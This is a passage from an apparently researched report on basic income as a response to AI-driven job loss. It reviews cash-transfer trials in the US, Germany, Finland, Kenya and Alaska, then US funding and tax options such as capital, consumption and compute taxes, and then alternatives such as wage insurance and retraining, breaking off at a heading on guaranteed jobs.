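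The same self-interest could protect redundant workers during the transition. A nurse who thinks AI may take her job within five years has good reason to vote for generous support now. That reason would be strongest while most people still had jobs but few felt secure in them. Later, the machines' owners would know they would never need that support, and everyone else would have to rely on outnumbering them.

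### Is support cheap enough to be safe?

Paying every American $30,000 a year would cost about a third of what the US economy now produces. If output grew tenfold, the same payment would cost about 3 percent. A government that could make everyone comfortable for so little might do it out of decency, or to avoid trouble.

A low cost makes support easier to give, but governments still need a reason to give it. Equatorial Guinea's rulers could have paid for clinics with a small part of the country's oil money and mostly didn't. Rich countries gave about a third of 1 percent of their national income in foreign aid in 2024, although many people abroad badly needed more. Those people could do nothing to demand it. Governments would probably treat their own citizens better, since most people care more about their compatriots than about foreigners. But the support in the American example would take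 about ten times the share of national income that rich countries gave in aid.

### When support would last

Support would be most likely to last in countries where people had a legal right to it, enforced by courts, before the state stopped needing their labour. Elections would also have to remain hard to cancel, either because cancelling them took the cooperation of many people or because the AI systems that ran the state would refuse to help. Without elections, support would last only while the ruler feared the public or was kind. Support would be safer still if judges, soldiers and officials lived on the same payment as everyone else, since they would lose their own income by helping to abolish it. Norway could probably meet these conditions if it acted in time.

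Countries with little AI of their own would face a different problem, which Harari raised about Bangladesh. Bangladesh's government would still depend on its citizens for taxes and might badly want to help them, but they would have much less income to tax and could not vote in the countries that collected the profits.

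## What have basic income trials found?

Most people who received a basic income in trials kept working, though in some trials they worked an hour or two less a week. Many also felt better, but in the most thorough American trial the improvement lasted only a year. The trials are good evidence of how extra cash affects people with ordinary working lives, but much weaker evidence of how people would live on cash if nobody would pay for their work, because no researcher has been able to create that situation.

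### Basic income and its relatives

A universal basic income is regular cash paid to every individual, regardless of means or work. Most recent trials in rich countries tested a guaranteed income, which also pays regular cash without conditions, but only to a chosen group, usually people on low incomes. A negative income tax pays the full amount to people who earn nothing and less to people who earn more.

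Suppose each scheme offers up to $1,000 a month. The guaranteed income is open to people who earn less than $2,000 a month when they enrol, and the negative income tax payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned.

| Monthly payment | Ana earns nothing | Ben earns $1,500 | Carla earns $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Guaranteed income | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
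| Negative income tax | $1,000 | $250 | $0 |

If Ben's pay rises by $300, his payment stays the same under a basic income or a typical American guaranteed income pilot. Under the negative income tax, he gains only $150 overall, so he has less reason to take on extra work.

Taxes can remove much of the difference. If a 50 percent tax on all earnings funded the universal payment, Ben would pay $750 and receive $1,000, leaving him $250 better off, the same as under the negative income tax. If nobody earned anything, all three schemes would pay everyone $1,000. The differences between the schemes therefore matter more for interpreting the trials than for supporting people who are economically redundant.

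### Who proposes it as an answer to AI

Elon Musk said in 2018 that universal income would become necessary if AI took over most human jobs, according to the television station KVIA. He has since predicted that work will be optional in less than 20 years, that nobody will need to save and that "there will be universal high income" (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). No trial has paid anything like a high income, and the most generous of the main ones paid €1,200 a month.

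Knight also quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Amodei thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, and names universal basic income as one way to provide it. Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund the OpenResearch trial in the United States, but said in May 2026 that he no longer thought fixed cash payments would be enough on their own.

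German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, previously cautious about basic income, has acknowledged that it deserves serious consideration because of AI. His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, suggested that it could cushion the disruption. *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026), which summarises their remarks from a Deutsche Welle article, also reports a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that AI will eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and that a similar number of new ones will appear. That would be a difficult period of job change rather than mass redundancy, and the existing trials are much more informative about such a period than about the future Musk describes.

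Technology leaders have a stake in basic income. Mureithi (2026) warns in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* that a guaranteed payment could help companies win acceptance for disruptive technology while a few people kept ownership and the gains. But Altman's funding doesn't seem to have biased the OpenResearch trial. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, and several results disappointed supporters of basic income.

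### The main trials

In four of the five cases below, the people or villages that received the money were chosen at random, so later differences between the groups are probably due to the payments. Alaska's dividend is a natural experiment, so economists have to estimate what would have happened without it.

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Comparison group | Work | Income apart from the payment | Health and wellbeing |
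|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, United States, 2020–2023 | 1,000 adults aged 21–40 on low incomes | $1,000 a month for 3 years | 2,000 similar adults, paid $50 a month | Employment down 3.9 points; 1–2 fewer hours a week | Down about $1,800 a year | Wellbeing up in the first year only; few effects on health |
| Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, Germany, 2021–2024 | 107 adults aged 21–40 living alone | €1,200 a month for 3 years | 1,580 similar adults | No change in employment; 1.3 fewer hours a week, not statistically significant | No clear change | Lasting gains in mental health and life satisfaction |
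| Finland, 2017–2018 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for 2 years, replacing a similar benefit | Others on the same benefit | No clear change in year one; about 6 more days of work in year two | Total income, including the payment, up 9–11% | Less use of psychiatric medicines |
| GiveDirectly, Kenya, since 2018 | About 23,000 adults in 195 villages | $22.50 a month for 12 years or for 2, or about $500 at the start | 100 villages without payments | No change in total hours; more self-employment | Up | Less depression |
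| Alaska, since 1982 | All residents | A yearly dividend, often $1,000–$2,000 | A weighted mix of other states | No change in employment; part-time work up 1.8 points | Not measured | Mixed |

### Did people work less?

The clearest evidence of a fall in employment comes from OpenResearch. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, combined surveys with records that employers file with the state. The payment raised the average participant's household income by about 40 percent. Employment was 3.9 percentage points lower among recipients than in the comparison group. Both sources showed a fall, but its exact size is uncertain because the surveys alone gave 2.2 points and the employers' records alone gave 6.6.

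Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. For every dollar the project paid out, the household's other income fell by about 29 cents. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in job quality and could rule out even a small one, although supporters had hoped that people would use the security to find better jobs. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but were not clearly more likely to start one.

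*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on employment in Germany. The German trial had about a tenth as many recipients as the American one, so it could rule out only changes of more than about 5 percentage points in either direction. The American fall in employment was smaller than that, so the two results are compatible. Working time fell by about 1.3 hours a week in Germany and 1.4 in the American surveys, but the German figure is not statistically significant, largely because the trial had fewer recipients.

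Many smaller American pilots have the same problem. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) reviewed 122 of them in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. In the 30 randomised trials with published results on employment, employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But in the four of these trials with at least 500 recipients, it fell by an average of 3.2 points.

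The larger trials deserve more weight. Half of the thirty trials had 151 recipients or fewer. If a trial has 150 people in each group and about half of them have jobs, chance alone can produce a gap of 11 percentage points in employment between the groups. The average trial also lost touch with 37 percent of its participants, and some trials counted unpaid care at home as employment. Los Angeles ran a larger trial, paying 3,202 people $1,000 a month for a year, but the researchers lost 55 percent of the original sample.

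The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion from more than 40 pilots: cash strengthens employment. The organisation campaigns for such payments and funded some of the early pilots. Its review found that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 percent of programmes, but it combines randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. Many pilots also ran while the job market was recovering from the pandemic, so employment could have risen without the payments. If employment rose from 50 to 60 percent among recipients but from 50 to 63 percent among similar people without the payment, the cash probably reduced employment by 3 points, even though the recipients' figures alone would suggest success.

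Finland's trial tested a different idea, that unemployed people stay out of work because they lose their benefits when they find a job. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021) calculate in *Removing Welfare Traps* that an unemployed person who took a job at €2,000 a month would normally keep only about a third of the pay after taxes and lost benefits. Recipients of the basic income kept well over half, because they still received the €560 after they started work. They also no longer had to look for work to receive the money.

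Neither change increased employment much. In the first year, recipients worked 1.5 days more than the comparison group's average of 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second year they worked 6.6 days more, but the government had just tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefit, which affected the two groups differently. In the official summary, *Results of the basic income experiment* (Ministry of Social Affairs and Health and Kela, 2020), the economist Kari Hämäläinen concludes that for some of these people, neither bureaucracy nor money was the main obstacle to finding work. Many had been unemployed for a long time, and about a third had only a basic education.

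Alaska has paid its dividend for more than forty years. *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?* (Peck, 2023) puts it at around $2,000 per person, or $3,900 for an average household. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before the dividend began. It found no effect on employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points.

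Their explanation is that Alaskans spend much of the money locally, so shops and restaurants hire more people, which offsets any wish to work less. Employment did respond more positively in businesses that serve local customers than in those that compete with other states. But this depends on employers needing people. If machines could cook and serve more cheaply than people, the extra spending would create few jobs, except where customers wanted a person to serve them.

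### When fewer hours would stop mattering

Today, when people work less, society loses what they would have produced. Someone who works 1.4 hours less a week works about 70 fewer hours a year, a loss of $1,750 if each hour produces $25 worth of goods or services. The government also collects less tax. In Germany, Bernhard and colleagues estimate that it loses about €90 a month in tax per recipient, or 7.5 percent of the payment, though the true figure could be zero.

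If AI reduced the value of the same labour to $3 an hour, 70 lost hours would cost $210 a year. If machines could do the work for almost nothing, the loss would be close to zero. A government funded by taxes on machines and their owners would lose little revenue. The most common objection to basic income, that people would stop working, therefore weakens as labour becomes less valuable.

However, the objection could be strongest shortly before that point. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages peak when machines can do much of the work but people must still do the rest. If a generous basic income led nurses or electricians to cut their hours during that period, output could fall by more than it would today, so a payment that made sense after full automation might be too large ten years earlier.

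How people spend their free time would also matter more. OpenResearch participants, who recorded whole days in a phone app, used most of the time they gained for leisure and did not spend more time on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. German recipients spent 1.3 hours more a week with friends and slept longer. These changes involve only an hour or two a week, so they don't show how people would use the 40 hours freed by losing a full-time job.

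### Did people feel better?

The German trial produced the largest and most lasting gains. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that the payments improved mental health by 0.31 standard deviations and life satisfaction by 0.43. A gain of 0.31 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. A March 2026 update reported that a combined measure of wellbeing was almost as high 18 months after the last payment as during the programme.

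The gains may have lasted partly because recipients still had some of the money. They said they saved about a third of each payment, which would add up to more than €14,000 over three years. The results are also self-reported, and the volunteers came from more than two million applicants, so losing the draw might have disappointed some of the comparison group. Bohmann and colleagues examined disappointment and other possible biases and consider them unlikely to explain the effect. Disappointment should have faded after four and a half years.

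OpenResearch's small effects are harder to explain. Its participants were poorer, so $1,000 a month might be expected to help them more, but measures of their wellbeing returned to the comparison group's level after the first year. Bohmann and colleagues point out that the average American household in the trial had three members. If they shared the money equally, each had about $333 a month, whereas the German participants lived alone when they joined and could each decide how to spend their whole payment. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net. These explanations are plausible, but neither trial was designed to test them.

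Finland's evidence falls between the two. In interviews, recipients reported less strain, sadness and loneliness than the comparison group. But only 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the comparison group answered the survey, so those who answered may not have been typical. Hämäläinen, Simanainen and Verho (2025), in *Health effects of cash transfers*, used prescription records, which cover everyone, and found that the experiment reduced the use of psychiatric medicines by 8 to 11 percent. Hiilamo and Oberndorfer (2025), in *Partial basic income has positive and no heterogenous effects on mental health*, found that the mental health benefit did not vary between groups of recipients. However, most of the improvement faded after the payments ended, according to *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*.

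The improvement in the Finnish trial probably came from having more money rather than from freedom from benefit rules. Although the basic income was meant to replace a benefit of about the same size, recipients' average income rose by 9 to 11 percent. According to *Health effects of cash transfers*, some received overdue benefits, and those who found work kept the full payment. Most recipients also chose to keep claiming ordinary unemployment benefits, so they still had to meet the obligations attached to them.

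There is less evidence about wellbeing in Alaska. Brett Watson and colleagues found in *Universal Cash and Crime* (2020) that in the four weeks after the dividend arrives, police record about 8 percent fewer property crimes but about 10 percent more incidents involving drugs or alcohol. A yearly lump sum may have effects that smaller monthly payments would not.

Nearly everyone in the German trial kept working, which is the most important fact to consider when applying its result to the "useless class". Bohmann and colleagues say this probably contributed to the gains, and cite Jahoda's work on what a job provides besides pay. The trial therefore compared having a job and extra money with having only a job. In the Rohingya camps, where few people had work, cash alone did little for wellbeing.

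### When everyone in the village is paid

Kenya's trial comes closest to a real universal payment, because every adult in the chosen villages received one. The charity GiveDirectly makes the payments, and Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, compared three ways of delivering them:

- In 44 villages, each adult receives about $22.50 a month for 12 years, enough for basic food and perhaps a little more.
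- In 80 villages, each adult received the same amount for only 2 years.
- In 71 villages, each adult received about $500 at the start, in two instalments.

Two of the researchers helped found GiveDirectly, though the charity describes the study as independent. The researchers surveyed households about two years after the payments began, when all three groups had received roughly the same amount. They found no evidence that the money made people idle. In the 12-year villages, people worked fewer hours as hired farm labourers but slightly more in their own businesses, mostly small shops. The number of non-farm businesses rose by a quarter, and their revenue after costs nearly doubled.

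Because they expected the payments to continue, people in the 12-year villages invested more than those in the 2-year villages, even though both had received the same amount so far. They were also much more likely to join savings clubs, where members take turns collecting a larger sum. The single payment did at least as much for business as the 12-year promise, since a shopkeeper could buy her first stock immediately. But it reduced depression less than either monthly payment, perhaps because its recipients knew no more money was coming.

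These gains depended on useful work that people previously could not afford to start. A villager with a little capital could buy goods in town and sell them to neighbours who now had cash. If AI could run shops and deliveries more cheaply than any person, the same payment would still feed people, but they would start far fewer businesses with it.

### Why the results may not apply to redundant workers

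Most of the payments didn't last long enough for people to plan their lives around them, and a sensible person wouldn't give up a career for a three-year grant. At 5 percent interest, $1,000 a month for 40 years is worth about six times as much today as the same payment for three, so a permanent income might reduce work more. But the American recipients spent nearly all of each payment as it arrived instead of spreading it over their lives, which suggests the difference might be modest. Vivalt and colleagues also cite Baby's First Years, a trial that gave American mothers $333 a month for about six years without affecting their employment. Alaska's dividend is permanent but far too small to live on.

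Recipients also lived among people with jobs. In the OpenResearch trial, 58 percent of participants were employed at the start, and the rest could reasonably hope to find work. Their friends had jobs, and their children went to school to prepare for work. A trial can't show whether young people would still study if nobody expected them to work. In Kenya, when villagers did less farm labour for wages, workers from outside seem to have replaced them. If people across a whole country worked less, there would be no outside workers to replace them, though machines could do the work.

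In most trials, too few people received money to affect wages or prices. Bernhard and colleagues note that Germany has more than 80 million residents and that a larger programme's effects on the whole economy are hard to predict. Paying 107 people €1,200 a month doesn't raise rents, but if everyone received it, tenants might bid against one another for the same flats and lose part of the payment to higher rent.

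In Kenya, local wages rose in the 12-year villages. The researchers detected no change in consumer prices, but their estimates were not precise enough to rule out a substantial rise. Villagers could also buy from nearby markets whose other customers had received nothing, which would have held prices down. Land cannot be brought in from elsewhere, and households across the three groups reported that the value of their land had risen by more than the total they had received. Some of the increase came from new buildings and other improvements, but part of it was probably a higher price for the same land. A national payment might raise land prices in the same way.

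Outside donors funded the American, German and Kenyan payments, so Kenyan villagers did not have to pay higher taxes for their neighbours to receive $22.50. A government would have to raise the money for a national basic income.

Most importantly, hardly anyone in the trials depended on the payment to survive. The Kenyan villagers had farms and the Germans had wages. Finland's recipients were closer to being economically redundant because they were unemployed when the trial began, but they could also apply for other benefits, including help with rent.

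The trials also fixed the payment in advance, so recipients never had to defend it against cuts. Finnish recipients said they trusted institutions more and felt more able to influence things than the comparison group. That feeling has some value, but it doesn't mean they could stop a government from cutting their income. When the Finnish experiment ended in December 2018, recipients who still had no work could go back to ordinary unemployment benefit.

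## Could a basic income be paid for once wages no longer provide most income?

A rich country could pay for a basic income without taxing wages if AI made its economy much larger and its government could tax the owners of AI and other capital. The United States would struggle to afford one today. A country that lost jobs to foreign AI companies might never be able to afford one on its own.

### What $12,000 each would cost

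About 340 million people live in the United States, so paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost about $4.1 trillion. That is 13 percent of the country's annual output of roughly $31 trillion, and nearly four-fifths of the $5.2 trillion that the federal government collected in the 2025 fiscal year. The government spent about $1.8 trillion more than it collected that year, so most of the money would have to come from new taxes or cuts to other programmes. A payment of $12,000 is only about three-quarters of the official poverty line for a person living alone.

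The net cost is lower than the gross cost of $4.1 trillion, because many people would pay some or all of their basic income back in tax. Personal income is roughly 80 percent of output (Korinek and Lockwood 2026, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*), so a flat tax of about 16.5 percent on all of it would raise the full $4.1 trillion. Someone with an income of $30,000 would pay $4,950 and receive $12,000, a gain of $7,050. Someone with $73,000 would roughly break even, and someone with $200,000 would lose $21,000. The government could also use the basic income to replace part of existing benefits. About 70 million people receive Social Security, and replacing the first $12,000 of each person's benefit would save up to $0.8 trillion.

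Mass redundancy would bring the net cost closer to the gross cost. If most people had no other income, they would have little to pay back, and a small group of owners would have to cover nearly the whole $4.1 trillion.

Growth would make the same payment much easier to afford:

| | Today's economy | Twice as large | Five times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual output | $31 trillion | $62 trillion | $155 trillion |
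| Cost of $12,000 each, as a share of output | 13% | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Payment per person if the cost stays at 13% of output | $12,000 | $24,000 | $60,000 |

These figures are in today's prices. A payment that stayed at $12,000 would leave recipients further behind as the economy grew, especially if land became more expensive. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* therefore suggests linking the payment to total output or capital. But a payment that kept pace with output would not shrink as a share of the economy.

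### Why taxes on wages would not be enough

Payroll taxes provide about a third of US federal revenue, and the personal income tax provides about half. Most of the income people report is wages, so taxes on work probably bring in about two-thirds of federal revenue, or $3.5 trillion. If AI replaced workers, this revenue would shrink just as more people needed support.

Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise, as a share of output:

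maximum revenue = *s* / (1 + *ε* × *s*)

Here *s* is the labour share, and *ε* measures how strongly people cut working hours when take-home pay falls. If *ε* is 0.5 and the labour share is 60 percent, the maximum is 46 percent of output. If the labour share is 10 percent, the maximum is 9.5 percent, and the government would have to take about 95 percent of wages to reach it.

The government could still raise enough revenue if the economy grew enough. Suppose output doubles while the labour share falls from 60 to 10 percent. Wages fall by two-thirds, and at today's rates the taxes on them fall by about $2.3 trillion. To replace that revenue and pay for the basic income, the government needs another $6.4 trillion. Owners of capital and land now receive about $56 trillion, so an extra tax of about 11.5 percent on their income would be enough. Without any growth in output, the extra tax would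 have to be about 25 percent. The real rates would be higher, because some of this income only replaces worn-out equipment and owners would shelter some of the rest from tax.

### What else could governments tax?

| Tax | What it could raise in today's US economy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate profits | About $450 billion a year now; all profits together are roughly $4 trillion | Can discourage investment; companies can move profits abroad |
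| Capital gains | At most $100–200 billion for each 10-point increase in the rate | Owners can avoid it by not selling |
| Consumption | About $4.1 trillion at a rate of 20% | Encourages evasion; misses income that owners reinvest |
| Land and other natural resources | At most about $1.6 trillion | Hard to separate the value of land from what people have built on it |
| Compute | Depends on how much exists and who owns it | Makes AI more expensive to build |
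| AI services for consumers | $20 billion at a rate of 20%, if households spend $100 billion on them | Raises little until households spend much more on AI |

In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed the first two in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that governments could finance a basic income "through taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax". *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reported this as part of a wider set of proposals from the company. The idea is less definite than that headline suggests, because Amodei gives no rates, doesn't define a "relevant" company and would use these taxes only if the loss of work were large and permanent.

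Neither tax could pay for a basic income today, since it would cost about as much as all American companies earn in profit. Amodei expects rapid growth to enlarge the tax base. That is reasonable for profits but less certain for capital gains, because people owe the tax only when they sell. The founder of an AI company can borrow against her shares instead of selling them, and under current US law her heirs would never owe income tax on the gains she made during her lifetime.

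Taxing profits does the least harm when it falls on what economists call rents, meaning returns above the minimum needed to persuade someone to invest. If a company would have built a data centre for a return of 8 percent and earns 40 percent, taxing most of the difference would not have stopped it from building. Korinek and Lockwood think these rents could be large if a few companies dominate AI. But some of that 40 percent may be a reward for risking failure, and investors would take fewer risks if the government taxed successful investments heavily and gave nothing back for failed ones.

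As long as people still do most of the spending, Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax consumption, because a constant rate doesn't penalise saving. Suppose someone has $100,000 and can earn 10 percent a year. With a 25 percent consumption tax, she can buy $80,000 worth of goods now or $88,000 worth next year, so waiting still gets her 10 percent more. A 50 percent tax on investment income would cut that gain to 5 percent. A consumption tax also raises money from people who live off existing wealth.

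The tax rate would have to be high, though. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent could replace all current US taxes. Adding a $12,000 basic income would raise it to about 57 percent. More people would evade a tax that high, or do things for themselves to avoid it, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Recipients would also pay the tax whenever they spent their basic income, so the payment would buy less than its face value.

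Many countries already have systems for collecting a consumption tax. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) notes that all 38 OECD countries except the United States have a value-added tax, a consumption tax that businesses collect at each stage of production. Anthropic also supports further study of taxes on compute and AI output, although such taxes would reduce its profits.

A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems process and generate, works like any other consumption tax if only households pay it. But if businesses pay it too, a bakery that uses AI for bookkeeping might go back to a slower method to avoid the tax. A tax on compute has a similar problem because it discourages companies from building something productive. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore mostly save taxes on compute and robots for a later stage, when consumption taxes no longer raise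 enough.

### If AI's owners stopped spending

Very little of the economy's output might go to human consumers if a few owners already had everything they wanted and reinvested nearly all their profits, or if AI systems controlled the spending. A consumption tax would then raise little, no matter how productive AI became.

Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing this wealth to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow for later. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which they put at about 4 percent. With other plausible values, the best tax rises to about 11 percent.

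Suppose AI capital is worth $100 trillion and would grow by 20 percent a year if untaxed. A 4 percent tax at the end of each year raises $4.8 trillion in the first year and leaves the capital growing by about 15 percent a year. An 11 percent tax raises $13.2 trillion in the first year but cuts growth to about 7 percent. After 14 years, the 4 percent tax raises more each year than the 11 percent tax would. People who had just lost their wages might not be able to wait that long. Either tax would also raise this money only if a government could still make whoever controlled the AI pay it.

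### How productive would AI have to be?

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, tries to calculate when AI profits alone could fund a basic income. The target is $12,000 a year for each American adult, or 11 percent of output. The model assumes that:

- machines can do 42 percent of tasks, and this share stays fixed;
- AI creates no new kinds of work for people;
- operating AI and complying with regulations uses up 60 percent of the income it generates;
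- the government collects 14.5 percent of what is left, based on the average rate that large American companies actually pay in federal tax.

Under these assumptions, AI would have to become about 5.6 times as productive at the tasks it can do as automation is today. This threshold ranges from 4.8 to 7.6 depending on operating costs, and from 4.9 to 6.4 depending on how easily machines can substitute for workers. Government revenue matters more, and the threshold would fall to about 3.2 if the state collected a third of the income after costs. At today's tax rate, a smaller payment costing 5 percent of output would require AI to be about 3.3 times as productive as today's automation.

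However, the main threshold of 5.6 is impossible under the model's own assumptions. If 60 percent of AI's income goes on costs and the government takes 14.5 percent of the rest, it receives 5.8 cents of every dollar of that income. Raising 11 percent of output would then require AI's income to equal about 190 percent of output, but it cannot exceed 100 percent. With these costs, the government would have to collect at least 27.5 percent of what remains, however much AI improved. Even if it collected a third, AI would have to generate about 83 percent of all income.

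The calculation therefore gives even stronger support to Nayebi's broader conclusion that better AI won't pay for a basic income without better tax collection. It doesn't show that a basic income is unaffordable, because it counts only revenue from AI. The estimate of operating costs is also very uncertain, and the government could tax the income that those costs provide to others, such as electricity companies.

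Nayebi also finds that a basic income is easier to fund if a few AI companies make very large profits. Competition would leave less profit to tax, but it would lower prices for customers. The lost tax revenue is a reason to have other taxes ready before breaking up a monopoly, but it doesn't justify protecting one.

### The case for taxing capital heavily

Paying for a basic income is a smaller task than stopping a few families from owning nearly everything. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* is mainly about this concentration of ownership. It builds on the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that the gap between the rich and everyone else keeps growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

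Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. When the rich accumulated more equipment, each addition was less useful without more workers to operate it, so returns fell and workers became more valuable. Full automation would remove this check on inequality because robots wouldn't need workers, and the families that saved most would keep getting richer relative to everyone else.

They conclude that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital, or at least on capital income, would be essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality. A flat consumption tax could pay for a basic income but would let ownership become ever more concentrated. A progressive consumption tax would be risky because the rich could postpone spending until a friendlier government lowered the rate.

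Trammell and Patel acknowledge that their tax would slow growth, and by more than a capital tax would today, because growth would come from accumulating machines. If capital earned 10 percent a year, a tax of 2 percent of its value would leave it growing by 8 percent. After 50 years there would be about 60 percent less capital than without the tax, unless the people who received the money invested some of it. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily, because people seem to care less about what they leave to heirs than about what they will spend themselves, so a tax on inheritances should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would.

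They also doubt that land taxes would be enough. Natural resources currently account for about 5 percent of the world's income, and landowners would give up their land if the tax on it were higher than the rent. Five percent of US output would not pay for a $12,000 basic income today, but it would if the economy were five times as large. A land tax might therefore keep people out of poverty without reducing inequality much.

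Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that workers would pay for a capital tax as long as they still had jobs. If savers insist on earning 5 percent after tax, a 50 percent tax on returns requires a new machine to earn 10 percent before tax. Companies then buy fewer machines, so workers produce less and earn lower wages. A worldwide tax would stop owners from avoiding it by moving their money to another country, but they could still spend the money instead of investing it.

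This is a strong argument against introducing the tax too early. It weakens as wages become a smaller part of people's income, and it no longer applies in the fully automated economy that Trammell and Patel describe, where the tax's main drawback would be slower growth. Albrecht doubts that the labour share would ever fall to zero and points out that governments could tax consumption or land instead. Taxing those is probably the better way to fund a basic income during the transition.

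### When capital can leave

Capital is easier to move than people. A factory's owner can let it wear out and build the next one in another country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor who owns the same amount of capital in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. That country would have twice as much of her capital as the other after about a decade if returns are 5 percent a year, and after one year if they are 100 percent.

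Full automation would also remove one reason companies stay in high-tax places, which is their need for skilled workers. A robot factory could go almost anywhere with enough energy. A tax haven might even grow so quickly that other countries could no longer punish it.

More than 130 countries tried to limit this kind of competition in 2021 by agreeing that large multinationals should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits wherever they operate. But in January 2026, governments agreed to exempt US-based companies, which include most of the leading AI companies, from the main parts of the system.

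### Countries without AI companies

Some countries might have little left to tax if AI replaced their workers. In the Philippines, for example, about 1.8 million people work in call centres and other outsourced services, which bring in roughly $40 billion a year, mostly from foreign customers. If those customers switched to American AI, the Philippine government would lose tax revenue from the workers' wages and spending, while the new profits would go to companies in the United States.

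One proposal, from the tax specialist David Gamage and described by Anthropic, would tax multinationals according to where their customers are. It would treat a company and its subsidiaries as one business and divide its profits between countries by sales. This would help countries that bought a lot of AI much more than countries that used to sell the work AI replaced. If an AI company made $100 billion in profit and 1 percent of its sales were in the Philippines, the country could tax $1 billion of that profit. A 25 percent tax would raise $250 million, or about $2 per Filipino.

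Nayebi suggests that countries importing AI could also use withholding taxes, which local customers deduct from their payments to a foreign supplier. These are easier to collect because the money hasn't left the country yet. But the supplier may raise its prices to compensate, and tax treaties often limit the rate.

Poor countries could not count on catching up either. Many have grown quickly by combining imported machines with cheap labour, but Trammell and Patel expect full automation to remove that advantage. Some countries could tax minerals or energy, but income from natural resources is such a small share of the world's income that even owning all of them would not make the poorest countries rich. Foreigners also already own many of the resources in those countries.

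The remaining option is to share revenue directly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* states that full automation would require a globally administered basic income. Paying everyone in the world $3 a day, the extreme poverty line, would cost around $9 trillion a year, or 8 percent of the world's present output. It could cost less, because a dollar buys more in poor countries. If the world economy grew fivefold, the cost would fall below 2 percent of output, which is still several times the share of income that rich countries now give in aid.

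Nayebi argues that people all over the world have a fair claim to AI profits, along with the countries where AI companies are based, because they supply the data, minerals and labour that AI depends on. This is a good moral argument, but people in other countries cannot press their claim by voting in American elections. Governments would also need a way to deliver the money. Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) cites an estimate that only 52 percent of the world's people have any form of social protection, such as a pension or unemployment benefit.

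## What else has been proposed, and would it protect people's influence as well as their income?

Few of the alternatives to basic income would protect people's influence. Wage insurance, retraining and similar measures work only while employers still want people, and shares in AI companies could replace wages without giving their owners much say. Slower automation would protect influence better, because employers and governments would continue to need workers. But it would mean giving up a lot of output, and a country would find it hard to slow down alone.

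### Help for people who can still find work

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a laid-off worker takes a job at lower pay. One American scheme, for workers aged 50 or over who lost their jobs to foreign trade, paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $50,000 a year to $42,000 would get $4,000 a year. Benjamin Hyman and colleagues found in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) that people eligible for the scheme went back to work sooner. The scheme paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue. Anthropic, which recommends wage insurance, notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

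The scheme assumes that the worker can find a job paying $42,000. If the best available job paid $3 an hour, or about $6,000 a year, half the difference between her old and new pay would be $22,000 a year, and she would use up her $10,000 in less than six months.

Retraining has a similar limit, because it can't work if no industry is short of workers. The evidence on ordinary government programmes is mixed, but short courses that prepare people for particular employers have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues examined randomised trials of such courses in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2020) and found that the courses raised earnings by more than 10 percent, largely by getting people into better-paid industries.

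Governments can also pay firms to keep or train staff. Anthropic published a collection of such ideas in October 2025. One, from the think tank American Compass, would give employers $10,000 a year for each trainee. Another would correct a bias in the US tax code, which lets firms deduct the full cost of an AI system immediately but restricts what they can deduct for training.

Subsidies for keeping staff get more expensive as AI improves. Suppose a clerk costs her employer $50,000 a year and AI has cut the value of her work to $40,000. A tax credit of $10,000 is enough to save her job. If the value falls to $6,000, the credit has to be $44,000, which is most of what she costs. Anthropic acknowledges that such schemes have preserved jobs during temporary shocks but can prop up unproductive firms.

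### Guaranteed jobs

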